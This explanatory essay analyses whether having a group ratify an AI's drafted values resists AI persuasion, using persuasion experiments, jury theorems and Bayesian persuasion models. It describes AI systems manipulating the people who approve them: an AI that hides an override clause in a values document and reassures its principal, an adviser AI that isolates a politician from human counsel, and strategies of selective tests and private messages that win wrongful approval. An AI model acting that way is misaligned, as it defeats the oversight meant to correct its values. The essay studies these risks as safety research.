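# Group approval of AI values as a safeguard against persuasion

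## What does it mean for a group to ratify an AI's values?

Ratification of an AI system's values is a formal decision by people to accept or reject a drafted set of values. The drafter may be a company, a committee or, as is increasingly plausible, another AI system. An AI drafter poses a particular problem because it may also be able to influence the people who decide. One possible safeguard is to have a group decide instead of a single person.

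Suppose the head of an AI company tells the company's most capable system to "make the next system aligned", meaning that the successor should pursue ends that people endorse. The system returns a thirty-page statement of values with a two-page summary that covers honesty, care for users and respect for the law. A clause on page nineteen permits the successor to override people's stated wishes where it judges that their long-term welfare requires it. The head of the company reads the summary, asks the system a few questions about the rest, receives clear and reassuring answers, and signs. The system has followed its instructions throughout, and the clause on page nineteen now applies to the successor.

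Whoever signs here is the *principal*, the person or body whose instructions and approval an AI system should follow. The signature's value depends on how the system obtained it.

### Instruction-following and the single principal

The case resembles one that Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, expects developers to face. In posts from 2024 and 2025, he compared two goals developers might give an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to reason and learn about any topic. A value-aligned AGI would act on its own good understanding of what humans care about. An instruction-following AGI would want only to do what its principal tells it, as the principal intended. Herd compares the second kind to a good employee, who repeats a task back before starting and wouldn't clear the boss's diary for a month just because the boss seemed to need a holiday.

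Herd thinks instruction-following is both easier and more likely, because developers don't have to settle ethics before they launch anything, the principal can correct a misunderstanding with a further instruction, and the people who run AI projects would rather stay in charge. He would prefer to stop AGI development altogether, but he works on instruction-following because he doubts that humanity will stop.

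Instruction-following is also meant as a stepping stone to a value-aligned system. At first the system needs to obey only approximately, as long as the principal orders it to be honest about its goals, to predict the results of a plan before acting on it, and to help repair its own faults as it grows more capable. With enough of this help, people might work out how to build a value-aligned system and hand control to it. The plan assumes that capabilities grow slowly enough for people to question and retrain the system between advances.

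Approval matters most at the handover. Until then, the principal can replace a bad instruction with a better one. Afterwards, the successor acts on whatever the document contains, and the principal may have no practical way to withdraw it.

Approval is a weak test of an AI's values when the AI can influence the people who give it. One problem Herd identified in May 2025 is that a system trained to complete its latest instruction has a reason to resist anything that would stop it, including a change of mind by the principal. The same reasoning applies to approval. If the task is to produce an aligned successor and get it approved, the system can write values that the principal would endorse on a full understanding, or it can keep manipulating the principal until they approve. A system that aims only to complete the task has no reason to prefer the honest approach.

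Herd proposes to guard against manipulation by giving the system standing orders against it and by asking the right questions while the system is still too weak to control anyone. This could work against crude manipulation, since language models understand reasonably well what "manipulation" means, but it helps less with selection and emphasis. Any two-page summary omits most of a thirty-page document, so the drafter has to decide which consequences matter, which comparisons are fair and which doubts are worth mentioning. These are value judgements that the principal was supposed to make.

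The drafter doesn't need to intend any of this, either. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to win an audience's approval. A second model, GPT-4o mini, played the audience, using 20 personas based on film characters. The training made the first model's output more deceptive or inflammatory. The audience included no humans, so the experiment is evidence of how training for approval affects a model's output, but it doesn't measure how many people that output would mislead.

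The essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, which draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, raises a broader worry that even if developers solve alignment in a narrow sense, persuasive systems might still damage the process by which people reflect on what they want. It also offers some reassurance, since evolution should have made humans hard for an untrusted party to manipulate. But this argument has much less force when principals consult their own AI systems, which they regard as trusted. AI systems can already shift individual opinions in conversation, though how far they could move a wary approver is an empirical question.

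All this is separate from the more familiar fear that the principal will be a bad person. The pseudonymous writer cousin_it argues in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026) that such an arrangement would probably end terribly. Herd's companion essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), is cautiously optimistic ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). He holds that people tend to improve under good circumstances, and that near-perfect power and knowledge are the best circumstances there are. Even if he is right about character, a well-meaning ruler would get most of that knowledge from the AI and could still be misled by its summaries.

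### Two ways to get the verdict wrong

A *persuader* is any party that tries to move the approvers towards a particular verdict, such as the AI system that wrote the draft, a company, a campaign or a state. *Persuasion* is any attempt to move the verdict by communication, including sound argument. *Manipulation* is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement, and so would fail if they saw clearly what was happening. It is hard to distinguish from other persuasion, because a person who has learned something and a person who has been manipulated may both report that they changed their mind for good reasons.

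*Persuadability* is how far arguments or pressure can move a verdict, whether or not the proposal deserves approval. Low persuadability is not a virtue by itself. A committee that rejects every draft is useless, even though no one can persuade it to approve one.

Approvers can make two kinds of error. *Wrongful approval* is accepting values that the approvers would reject if they were well informed and free from manipulation. *Wrongful rejection* is refusing values that they would accept under the same conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 100 drafts are bad in this sense. Under pressure from a persuader, the head of the company approves 10 of the 20 bad drafts and rejects 8 of the 80 good ones. A council facing the same persuader approves only 2 bad drafts but rejects 40 good ones. The council prevents 8 wrongful approvals but adds 32 wrongful rejections, so it is the better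 approver only if a wrongful approval does more than four times as much harm as a wrongful rejection.

In general, let *q* be the share of bad drafts, *a* the chance that the approver accepts a bad one, and *r* the chance that the approver refuses a good one. If the two errors cost *C*ₐ and *C*ᵣ, the expected loss per draft is

*q* · *a* · *C*ₐ + (1 − *q*) · *r* · *C*ᵣ.

There is a decent case that *C*ₐ is much the larger for the values of a powerful successor, because a rejected draft can be improved and resubmitted, while an approved one may be impossible to recall. But rejection can also leave an older and perhaps worse system in use, or let a less careful competitor deploy a successor first. Resubmission also gives the persuader another try. If a bad draft has a 10% chance of approval each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in seven attempts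 is about 52%, so a limit on resubmission may matter as much as the choice of approver.

Both definitions depend on what people would decide if they were well informed and nobody had manipulated them. *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, an essay that responds in part to Herd's proposal, questions whether there is any fact about what they would decide. It argues that a single human is a mess of conflicting urges, and that it is unclear how an AI system could turn that mess into one "intent" that survives hard cases, let alone do so for a group. This is a serious objection to any attempt to derive the right values from people's minds. It is a weaker objection to the study of persuasion, where an experimenter can write a flaw into the draft, such as the clause on page nineteen, and confirm beforehand that people reject it when they see it plainly. That method handles the clear cases, but for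 drafts on which informed people would disagree, "wrongful" may have no settled meaning.

### What changes when a group decides

Replace the head of the company with twelve people. That single change can bring in four different things.

Somebody is more likely to reach a clause on page nineteen if there are twelve readers instead of one. The gain shrinks if all twelve read only the summary, because they all miss the clause. This is *correlated error*, the tendency of approvers to make the same mistake at the same time.

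Who is in the group also matters. Twelve engineers from the company share training, colleagues and probably a stake in the launch, so an argument that persuades one of them is likely to persuade the rest. A nurse, a farmer and a retired judge would have different knowledge and weaknesses, but also different values. If they reject a draft that the engineers approved, they may have resisted the persuader better, or they may want something else.

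*Deliberation* is discussion in which participants exchange and weigh reasons before they decide. Discussion lets a member who has read something the others missed tell them about it. But it can also spread a persuader's case if the persuader wins over one member, who then repeats it to the others in good faith.

Finally, a group needs a decision rule to turn twelve opinions into one verdict. Seven votes in favour pass the draft under a simple majority but not under a two-thirds rule, which requires eight. Stricter rules also make it easier to block a draft than to get one approved. Under unanimity, a persuader who wants a bad draft approved must win over every member who would otherwise refuse, while a rival company that wants a good draft blocked needs to win over only one.

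Real procedures combine these ingredients differently. A postal ballot has many participants and a decision rule but no organised discussion. An expert panel has discussion, but among rather similar people. A *citizens' assembly* is a body chosen by lottery to resemble the public. It hears evidence, discusses it and makes recommendations, often leaving the binding decision to somebody else. If an assembly resisted a persuader better than a chief executive did, the cause could be its size, its mix of members, its discussions, its voting rule, or simply that its members were briefed more thoroughly.

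### How the persuader gets in

A persuader can send everyone the same public message, such as the summary, a speech or an advertising campaign. This takes little effort, but critics also see the message and can rebut it. A single misleading sentence can still reach every approver at once, so adding approvers adds little protection if none of them has another source of information.

With private, tailored messages, each member talks to the system alone, and the nurse hears about patients while the judge hears about the rule of law. The system might assure one member that the override clause will almost never apply and another that it will apply whenever lives are at stake. Neither can spot the contradiction unless they talk to each other, so discussion is more valuable against private messages than against a public one. Tailoring messages this way is a lot of work for human campaigners, but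 a language model can hold thousands of such conversations in parallel.

The persuader may also plant participants, either by getting its own people into the group or by running fake accounts in an open online process. Planted participants vote, and they create the appearance that independent people have reached the same conclusion. Discussion is a doubtful remedy when some participants work for the persuader, and controlling who joins the group matters more. A lone principal has no group to infiltrate, but the persuader can plant advisers instead.

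A fair comparison between one principal and a group therefore changes only who approves, keeping the persuader and the proposal the same. The same system should draft the proposal with the same aim, and both approvers should see the same thirty pages and receive the same briefing. For each type of approver, separate but similar people should also decide once without the persuader, because the comparison should measure how far the persuader changes the verdict rather than how often the approver says yes. The drafts should include both good and bad ones, because otherwise an approver that habitually refuses would appear to have good judgement.

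Holding the persuader fixed could mean fixing its total time or its time with each person. Suppose the head of the company talks with the persuader for an hour. A human lobbyist with one hour for a council of twelve has five minutes for each member, whereas an AI system can talk with all twelve for a full hour at the same time. Dividing the hour among the members tests the group against a persuader with limited time, so an experimenter who wants to learn how the group fares against an AI system has to give every member the full hour.

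## How easily can AI persuade one person?

Comparing a group with a single principal requires knowing how much an AI system can sway one person who decides alone. The most useful evidence comes from four experiments that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. The researchers preregistered all four, publishing their plans before they collected any data.

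In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Software assigned each participant at random to a human or a leading AI model, without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, so the researchers could subtract any shift not caused by persuasion.

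The 56 elite human debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted agreement by 8.3 points, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
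| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from their own experiment, where AI did slightly better than its overall average.)

The share of people who changed sides is more relevant to ratification than the 13-point shift, since an approver who moves from 20 to 33 still says no. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with humans. Some of those who switched presumably held their first opinion lightly. The policy questions also had no agreed right answer, so the figures measure how easily people were persuaded but not how many of the changes were mistakes.

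### What happened when the AI had to slow down

The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards, the debaters wrote longer messages and made about 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their results improved by only one point, which could easily be chance.

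Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed had a much larger effect. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7.

The likely explanation is the amount of information. The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. This is a correlation across only 13 averages, but it fits what happened when the researchers imposed the limits. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had got wrong.

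The result suggests that a slow-paced approval procedure would weaken an AI persuader without neutralising it. The slowed AI still moved people by about 9.7 points, so the limits removed only around 30% of its effect. They reduced it to the level of a coached elite debater, who could still persuade a principal to approve a bad draft.

The experiment also limited message length and speed together, so we can't tell whether the shorter messages or the longer waits made the difference. It didn't test the benefits people usually hope to get from a slow procedure, such as time to check a claim, reconsider it overnight or hear from an opponent.

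A limit on each message doesn't limit the total number of claims. At 12 claims per conversation, an AI that met the principal four times could make 48, more than the unconstrained AI made in one conversation. Nobody knows whether the persuasive effect of claims accumulates across meetings, but a month-long procedure would give the AI time to try. A cap on the total amount of argument would fit the finding better, but it would also exclude some sound arguments.

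### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated the same positions. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. Most of the effect therefore seems to fade within months, but not within days.

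The fourth experiment tested whether AI could change what people did with money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, when participants had a new £1 to give away, neither type of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

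This decay offers little protection if approval is final, but it is a reasonable argument for a second vote some months later, before the new values take effect, as long as the persuader has no contact with the group in the meantime. The effect of good arguments presumably fades too, so the group would need a fresh and balanced briefing before voting again.

### Moral opinions and harmful choices

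People might hold their moral views more firmly than their views on policy, and the question of what values an AI should have is closer to a moral one. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, then discussed them a week later with a chatbot that reasoned either from fixed moral rules or from the best overall consequences. Each chatbot moved people towards its own way of thinking. Two weeks afterwards, the groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations in attachment to rules, down from 0.90, and by 0.73 in concern for consequences, down from 0.98. The follow-up used the same dilemmas, so some people may have remembered their earlier answers.

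A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the chatbots affected people's views on subjects they had never raised. After the conversations, participants rated 11 new policies, including mandatory vaccination and government surveillance. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's attachment to rules, and Lyu and colleagues linked that change to lower support for the policies. The other chatbot had no comparable effect. The link depends on a statistical model of people's moral leanings, so it is weaker evidence than a plain difference between groups. But if the link holds, a system could change the standards a principal uses to judge a draft without mentioning the draft.

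*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested covert persuasion on 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong. The chatbot argued for leniency about acts a participant had judged harshly and for strictness about acts they had judged mildly. On a nine-point scale, the harsh ratings fell by about half a point and the mild ones rose by 1.25, and both changes lasted at least two weeks. The abstract describes the effects as growing over that time, but the change between the end of the conversation and the follow-up wasn't statistically significant. Extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the middle even without persuasion, which would produce the same pattern, although the researchers report checks against this. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so asking a principal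 whether they feel manipulated may not be a good way to detect manipulation.

People may not need good reasons to be persuaded. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports that four sentences of AI-written advice on everyday dilemmas were equally persuasive whether they were labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from a philosopher with a PhD. In a later experiment, 490 people first consulted an AI adviser that was either sensible or absurd. The absurd one recommended interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work. Participants noticed how bad this advice was, but the absurd adviser's next piece of moral advice still persuaded them about as much as the sensible adviser's did. In a third experiment, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though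 plainly absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring something like wrongful approval, because they decided in advance which choices were harmful. In a randomised trial, 233 people made hypothetical decisions about purchases or personal conflicts with help from an AI. Some of the AI systems had hidden instructions to steer participants towards a bad option. In the personal conflicts, participants switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with the manipulative AI and 13% with a neutral one. For purchases, the results section gives 61% and 28%, while the abstract gives 62% and 36%. Giving the manipulative AI a list of established psychological tactics barely changed these rates. Between 76% and 87% of participants described the manipulative systems as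 helpful.

Knowing more about an issue seems to help people resist AI persuasion a little. In the policy experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But the experts in those experiments were the persuaders, so it is still unclear how far an AI could sway a specialist reading a draft in their own field.

### Could an adviser win trust over months?

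Most of these conversations lasted minutes, nearly all were in text, and the participants were generally paid volunteers. None of them was making a real decision about an AI's values. The head of a company who has to approve a document setting out those values would know that an AI had written it, would have a great deal at stake and could ask colleagues for help, all of which might make persuasion harder. They would probably also have worked with the system for months, and people disagree about how that would affect their judgement.

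*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the dangerous system would be an excellent adviser whose advice it was nearly always sensible to take, not the salesman that people who worry about AI persuasion picture. In the essay's example, a politician ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, the state ends up spending $40 million on emergency repairs, and the politician learns to listen to the AI. Later the AI wants to turn the politician against a longtime human adviser. A think-tank report criticises the adviser's record, constituents send angry emails, and the chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work. When the politician asks for the case in the adviser's defence, the AI gives the weakest version. Much of this evidence traces back to the same AI, but the politician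 has no reason to suspect this.

According to the essay, such a system could probably get people to accept something slightly crazy, but probably couldn't convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. Rival AI systems might expose the lie, but only if they had the motive and the opportunity. A politician could refuse to trust any AI system, but might then lose to competitors who move faster because they trust AI.

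Sceptics reply that decision-makers already cope with biased advisers. Technical experts often exaggerate the threats from their own field or let their politics influence their advice, and democracies have survived this. Sceptics think AI advisers would pose a different problem only if events became so complicated that leaders couldn't follow them, even with help from opposing advisers, and had to defer on almost everything. In that case, they argue, the problem would be dependence on a more competent system rather than persuasion. Defenders of the essay answer that a human adviser rarely influences many decision-makers at once or summarises everything they read, and that leaders used to do most of the thinking about whether their advisers were right.

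Experiments lasting months might settle this, but they are scarce. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a start. It collects conversations in which people discussed one topic with the same AI model over four weeks, but its topics are climate change, maths anxiety and health misinformation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, although it covered only a series of five short conversations. Participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI that always argued for the right answer, always argued for the wrong one, or did each half the time. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that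 was always right.

Trust in these experiments usually started high and fell only when people saw the AI fail. An AI may therefore not need months of good service before people believe it, which counts against one part of the LessWrong argument. The finding also weakens the comparison with human advisers. Politicians learn whom to discount partly by seeing forecasts fail and budgets overrun, but nobody can check a successor's values against known correct answers before signing. The principal may have plenty of feedback on the system's earlier advice about budgets and hiring, but none on the document they are being asked to sign.

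## Does requiring more people to agree make persuasion harder?

If an AI system could persuade one approver, an obvious precaution is to require several to agree. In the simplest version, say, eleven people receive the same draft and vote in secret without discussing it, and the draft passes if enough of them vote yes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the classic argument for relying on a vote. Suppose a group votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer. Suppose also that each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that their mistakes are independent, so knowing that one voter is wrong doesn't help you predict whether another is. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the chance of a correct majority then rises towards certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's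 *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The more often you toss it, the more likely it is that most tosses land on the correct side.

For an AI's values, the right answer can simply be the verdict that is neither a wrongful approval nor a wrongful rejection. The theorem requires no deeper moral truth, as long as the right verdict doesn't depend on who votes or how. It doesn't apply to drafts on which informed members would still disagree.

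Now give eleven approvers a bad draft, and suppose that a persuader fools each of them independently with probability *p*. Under simple majority rule, the draft passes if at least six fall for it. The chance that exactly *j* of them do is

C(11, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)¹¹⁻ʲ,

where C(11, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from eleven. Adding this up for *j* = 6 to 11 gives the chance of wrongful approval. With *p* = 0.3 it is about 8%, so the group makes the mistake roughly a quarter as often as one person would.

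If a persuader has a 60% chance of convincing each voter independently, it wins a majority of 11 voters about 75% of the time, so the group does worse than one person. With 101 voters, the persuader wins about 98% of the time. Owen, Grofman and Feld proved that even when voters differ in skill, if their average chance of being right is below one half, the chance of a correct majority falls towards zero as the group grows.

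AI persuaders may already be close to that tipping point. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI persuaded 48% of a policy's opponents to switch sides and human persuaders 24–34%, though not every switch was a mistake. A group vote would widen this gap. If eleven such opponents each had a conversation and then voted independently, a human persuader would win a majority 3–13% of the time and an AI 45% of the time.

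A stricter voting rule protects better against a strong persuader, but it also blocks good drafts. The table shows how often a good draft would pass if each member accepted it with probability 0.9.

| Votes needed out of 11 | Bad draft, *p* = 0.3 | Bad draft, *p* = 0.6 | Good draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (simple majority) | 8% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 8 (two-thirds) | 0.4% | 30% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 3% | 70% |
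| 11 (unanimity) | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 31% |

The best rule depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose that one draft in five is bad, that the persuader fools each of eleven members 60% of the time, and that each member refuses a good draft 10% of the time. Raising the threshold from six votes to eight is then worthwhile unless a wrongful rejection does over six times as much harm as a wrongful approval. Raising it from ten votes to eleven is worthwhile only if a wrongful approval does at least about 58 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, because at least one member would refuse most good drafts.

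### One argument that fools everyone

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that members err independently. A secret ballot stops members from influencing each other's votes, but their errors can still be correlated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voters share evidence, concepts and methods, any of which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the persuader finds an argument that fools everyone, and that otherwise the persuader fools each member independently with probability 0.3. A majority then passes the bad draft with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.078, or about 26%, compared with about 8% if no argument could fool everyone at once.

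Part of this increase comes from a better persuader rather than from correlation, since the new argument also raises the chance of fooling a lone approver from 30% to 44%. Holding each member's overall risk at 30%, with the shared argument accounting for 20 percentage points of it, isolates the effect of correlation. The majority then approves about 20% of the time, still more than twice as often as with independent errors.

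Enlarging the group or making the voting rule stricter can't reduce the risk below that 20%, because an argument that fools everyone also wins a unanimous vote. In 2013, Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a jury theorem that allows for this kind of limit. In a very large group, the majority is almost always right when the shared circumstances favour the truth, almost always wrong when they favour the wrong answer, and right about half the time when they favour neither. In the example, the circumstances favour the truth 80% of the time, so no group can be right more often than that.

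Their theorem also assumes that voters face helpful circumstances at least as often as equally unhelpful ones. This is plausible for decisions in general, but less so for drafts that a persuader has written to exploit readers. People who judge most trials correctly may still be wrong in most trials where the witnesses lie but seem honest.

Some kinds of correlation do less damage. According to Lundberg (2017), Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion still holds if the average correlation between voters' information goes to zero as the group grows. Pivato (2017) reached a similar result for suitably chosen voting rules in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, and found that it can hold even when people influence one another through a social network. The average correlation can become very small in a large electorate because someone who shares opinions with a few friends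 has little connection to most other voters.

A persuader who addresses everyone keeps the average correlation between members' errors high. In the 26% example, the correlation between any two members' errors is about 0.32, whether the group has eleven members or a million. Kaniovski (2008) also proved that when votes are positively correlated, enlarging a group can make it less reliable up to a certain size, and further growth helps only beyond that size. Adding a few more people from the same background could therefore make the group less reliable.

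The voting rule matters more if the same argument fools nearly everyone. Suppose ten members read only the draft's summary and one reads all thirty pages. The careful reader can block the draft if approval must be unanimous, but changes only one vote under majority rule without discussion.

### A persuader who chooses the evidence

So far, the persuader's success rate has been fixed, but a capable persuader would adapt to whoever had to approve. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much a persuader could gain against a perfectly rational listener who knows exactly what the persuader is doing.

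In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants the right verdict. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which questions to ask witnesses, but has to report the results truthfully. An AI system is in the same position if it wants approval for its draft and designs the tests of that draft. Suppose the approver thinks there is a 30% chance that the draft is good and will approve it if that chance reaches 50%. She refuses if there is no test, and approves 30% of the time if the test fully reveals whether the draft is good.

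The system does best with a test that every good draft passes and that three-sevenths of bad drafts also pass. A draft then passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of the drafts that pass are good, so an approver who sees a pass puts the chance of a good draft at exactly 50% and approves. She approves 60% of the time, even though she knows that 70% of drafts are bad.

No test could get her approval more than 60% of the time. Her beliefs after the test must average out to her belief before it, which here means 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. The highest possible approval rate is therefore her initial probability divided by her approval threshold, or 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

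The test doesn't help her either, because she would be right 70% of the time with it and just as often if she rejected every draft. The system hasn't lied or hidden a result, so a standing order to be honest wouldn't prevent this, but an order to design the most informative test might.

The model assumes that the system can commit to a test in advance and that the approver knows exactly how lenient the test is. Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcome is the same if the persuader publicly chooses how much it will find out and then decides which verifiable findings to reveal. A published testing plan comes fairly close to this, but a persuasive conversation doesn't. The approver also needs a list of everything that might be true about the draft. *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong discussion that connects the model to persuasive AI, includes the objection that drawing up such a list would be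 practically impossible in most cases.

### What one sceptic can do

Now suppose three people make the decision, and all see the same test result. They each start with a 30% belief, so they end with the same belief, but they differ in how sure they need to be. Two approve if their belief is at least 50%. The third requires at least 75%, because she thinks a wrongful approval is three times as bad as a wrongful rejection.

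Under majority rule, the system can ignore her and still get 60% of drafts approved. Under unanimity, it needs a stricter test that only one-seventh of bad drafts pass. The approval rate then falls to 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.4, or 40%, and an approved draft has a 75% chance of being good. Every good draft still passes, while wrongful approvals fall from 30% of all drafts to 10%.

Unanimity does much better here than in the jury calculation, where it blocked 69% of good drafts. The jury calculation fixed the members' error rates, so a stricter rule could only reject more drafts. In this calculation, a stricter rule also gives the system a reason to provide better evidence. This makes it the better guide if such evidence is available. If nobody knows how to test a statement of values well enough to make a sceptic 75% sure, unanimity will block good drafts along with bad ones.

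The improvement comes from including the sceptic, not from having more people. A hundred members who all approve at 50% are no harder to persuade with a public test than one of them would be, and the sceptic deciding alone would protect as well as all three under unanimity. The best argument for a group here is that nobody may know beforehand who the sceptics are, and a larger and more varied group is more likely to include one.

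Members might also have information of their own, which the persuader doesn't control. But even a large number of them may not outvote a misleading message. *Social Media and Democracy* (2022) shows how a platform's messages can overturn Condorcet's conclusion that large electorates tend to choose correctly, even when voters know the platform's rule for sending messages. Once a message makes each voter more likely than not to choose the wrong option, a large electorate will almost certainly choose it.

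### When members want different things

*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) extends the model to groups whose members have different interests. A politician designs a trial of a policy, everyone sees the result, and the policy passes if it gets at least *k* votes.

In the simplest example, three voters consider a proposal that will give one of them a gain of 1.1 and each of the others a loss of 1. Each voter is equally likely to be the one who gains. Without evidence about who will gain, all three vote no, because each would lose 0.3 on average. If they knew who would gain, the other two would still vote no.

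But the politician can run a trial that identifies only one of the losers. Each of the other two voters now has an even chance of being the winner, which is worth 0.05 on average, so both vote yes. The proposal passes every time, with a different majority depending on the result, and all three voters are worse off than if they had never seen the evidence. An AI system could win approval in the same way for a draft that favoured one section of the public, by truthfully showing that some other section would lose.

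This can happen even when the voters would all agree if they knew the facts. Suppose everyone wants to reject both flawed and dangerous drafts, but some mind flaws more than others do. Evidence that makes danger seem less likely and minor flaws more likely will win over some members, and evidence pointing the other way will win over others. The persuader needs only one of these majorities at a time.

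Alonso and Câmara compared voters who see the politician's evidence with voters who decide without it. Under simple majority rule, the evidence never makes a majority better off and sometimes makes a majority worse off. Under unanimity, nobody is worse off on average, because anyone who expects to lose can refuse.

If the voters rank the possible versions of the proposal in the same order and would agree on which to accept, every voter does at least as well when more votes are required, all the way up to unanimity. If they agree on the order but not on which versions to accept, each has a preferred number of required votes, and some will find unanimity too strict. A majority still does at least as well under any supermajority rule as under simple majority, if a majority would have rejected the proposal without the evidence.

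The voters could try to get the same benefit by threatening to reject any proposal whose trial wasn't fully informative. Alonso and Câmara doubt that they would carry out the threat, because a majority would want to approve once a favourable but imperfect result came in. It would also be hard to prove in court that a trial wasn't informative enough, whereas anyone can check whether a proposal received eight votes.

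In an extension of the model, a politician who can't design the trial can do just as well by choosing an expert whose leanings are public, showing them the facts, and letting them advise the voters. Her best choice is someone less biased than she is but more biased than the voters. The reviewer who suits her best would therefore look reasonably independent. This is a good reason to let the approvers, rather than the drafter, choose who reviews an AI's draft.

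### Private messages

A persuader has another advantage if it can send each member a different message. Suppose three members vote by simple majority. Each starts with a 30% belief that the draft is good and approves if that belief reaches 50%. With a public message, the persuader could win 60% of the time.

Now suppose it writes to each of them privately. If the draft is good, it sends all three a favourable message. If the draft is bad, then with probability 9/14 it sends the favourable message to two members chosen at random and an unfavourable one to the third. With probability 5/14, it sends all three the unfavourable message.

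A member who receives a favourable message puts the chance of a good draft at 50% and approves. This is because the chance that the draft is good and she gets the message is 0.3, and the chance that the draft is bad and she gets it is also 0.3 (0.7 × 9/14 × 2/3, where 2/3 is the chance that she is in the chosen pair).

The draft therefore passes if it is good or if the system writes to a pair. Its probability of passing is 0.3 + 0.7 × 9/14 = 0.75, compared with 0.6 for a public message. Wrongful approvals rise from 30% of all drafts to 45%.

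Private messages help the system because it can mislead only as many members as it needs. A member will keep trusting favourable messages only if bad drafts don't produce them too often. A misleading public message counts towards that limit for all three members, although two votes are enough. If *n* members vote and *k* votes are needed, the same reasoning gives a maximum approval rate of 0.3 + 0.3 × *n*/*k*, as long as that doesn't exceed 1. For eleven members, this is 85% under simple majority, 71% with eight votes required and 60% under unanimity. When messages are private, a group that votes by majority can therefore be easier to persuade than a single principal, and a group that requires unanimity is only as hard to persuade as one.

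All of this assumes that each member acts only on her own message. She might instead consider when her vote would change the result. If the draft is good, the other two will approve it anyway. If it is bad and she has a favourable message, exactly one of the others has one too, so her vote decides the result. Her yes therefore matters only when the draft is bad, and she should vote no. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002) studied this problem and proved that, for voters with the same goals but different abilities, voting on your own information is rational only if no other majority or supermajority rule would serve the group better when everyone votes that way.

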